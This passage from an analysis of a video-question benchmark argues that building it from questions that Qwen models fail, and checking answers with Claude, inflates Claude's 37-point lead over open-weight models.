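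People scored 55.0%, far below the human scores of 80% to 96% on most benchmarks in earlier sections. Their four group scores are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that they answered about 25 questions per group. With about 100 questions in total, the overall score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Doubtful answers in the answer key may also have lowered the score. For 219 of the 840 questions, all on videos of at least a minute, Claude could neither confirm nor reject the marked answer.

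### How much of the gap comes from the filter

Removing the questions that one model answers correctly can make equally accurate models score differently. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, including 45 that both get right. If a researcher removes the 60 that the first model gets right, that model scores 0% on the remaining 40, while the second gets 15 right and scores 38%.

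Something similar seems to have happened here. Claude leads Molmo2, the best open-weight model, by 7.9 points on the unfiltered set and by 37.8 on Video-Index. From the unfiltered set to Video-Index, Claude's score falls by about 10 points, Molmo2's by almost 40 and Qwen3-VL-8B's by 46. All nine open-weight models scored below the 29.7% that random choice would get on Video-Index.

A model that simply couldn't answer the questions would score near chance, so scores far below chance mean that the models tend to choose particular wrong options. One question uses a reversed video of a butterfly emerging and asks what is happening. All nine open-weight models chose the natural direction, from insect to butterfly. The selection method favors such questions because it selects those on which the Qwen models are furthest from the right answer. Other small open-weight models may share Qwen's mistakes,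 especially if they are built on Qwen language models or trained on similar data.

Using Claude to check the answers may have widened the gap further. Song and colleagues removed 614 of 2,935 candidate questions because Claude judged that the frames contradicted the marked answer, though they did not use Claude's test scores to choose questions. Many of the 614 marked answers were probably wrong, and removing those questions improves the benchmark. But where Claude had misread the video, this step removed a question that Claude would probably have missed.

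Filtering against Qwen does not explain all of the extra 30 points. The unfiltered set contains many questions that any model can answer from the text, which makes strong and weak models look more alike. On that set, Molmo2 gained 18.4 points from the video and Claude gained 17.9, so Claude's lead came entirely from its higher blind score. On Video-Index, Claude gained 35.5 points and Molmo2 gained 14.2. Claude may well be much better at hard visual questions, but Video-Index can't measure how much better, because it was built from Qwen's failures and checked by Claude.

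The paper acknowledges that filtering against one model family can make a test unfair to that family. It leaves Qwen3-VL-8B out of its statistics on whether benchmarks rank models alike and publishes the unfiltered scores in an appendix. But it does not adjust the 37-point lead or test a version filtered against other families. Removing questions that Claude or Gemini can answer by the same shortcuts, and having people check the answers, would show how much of the lead depends on which model's failures are used to select hard questions.
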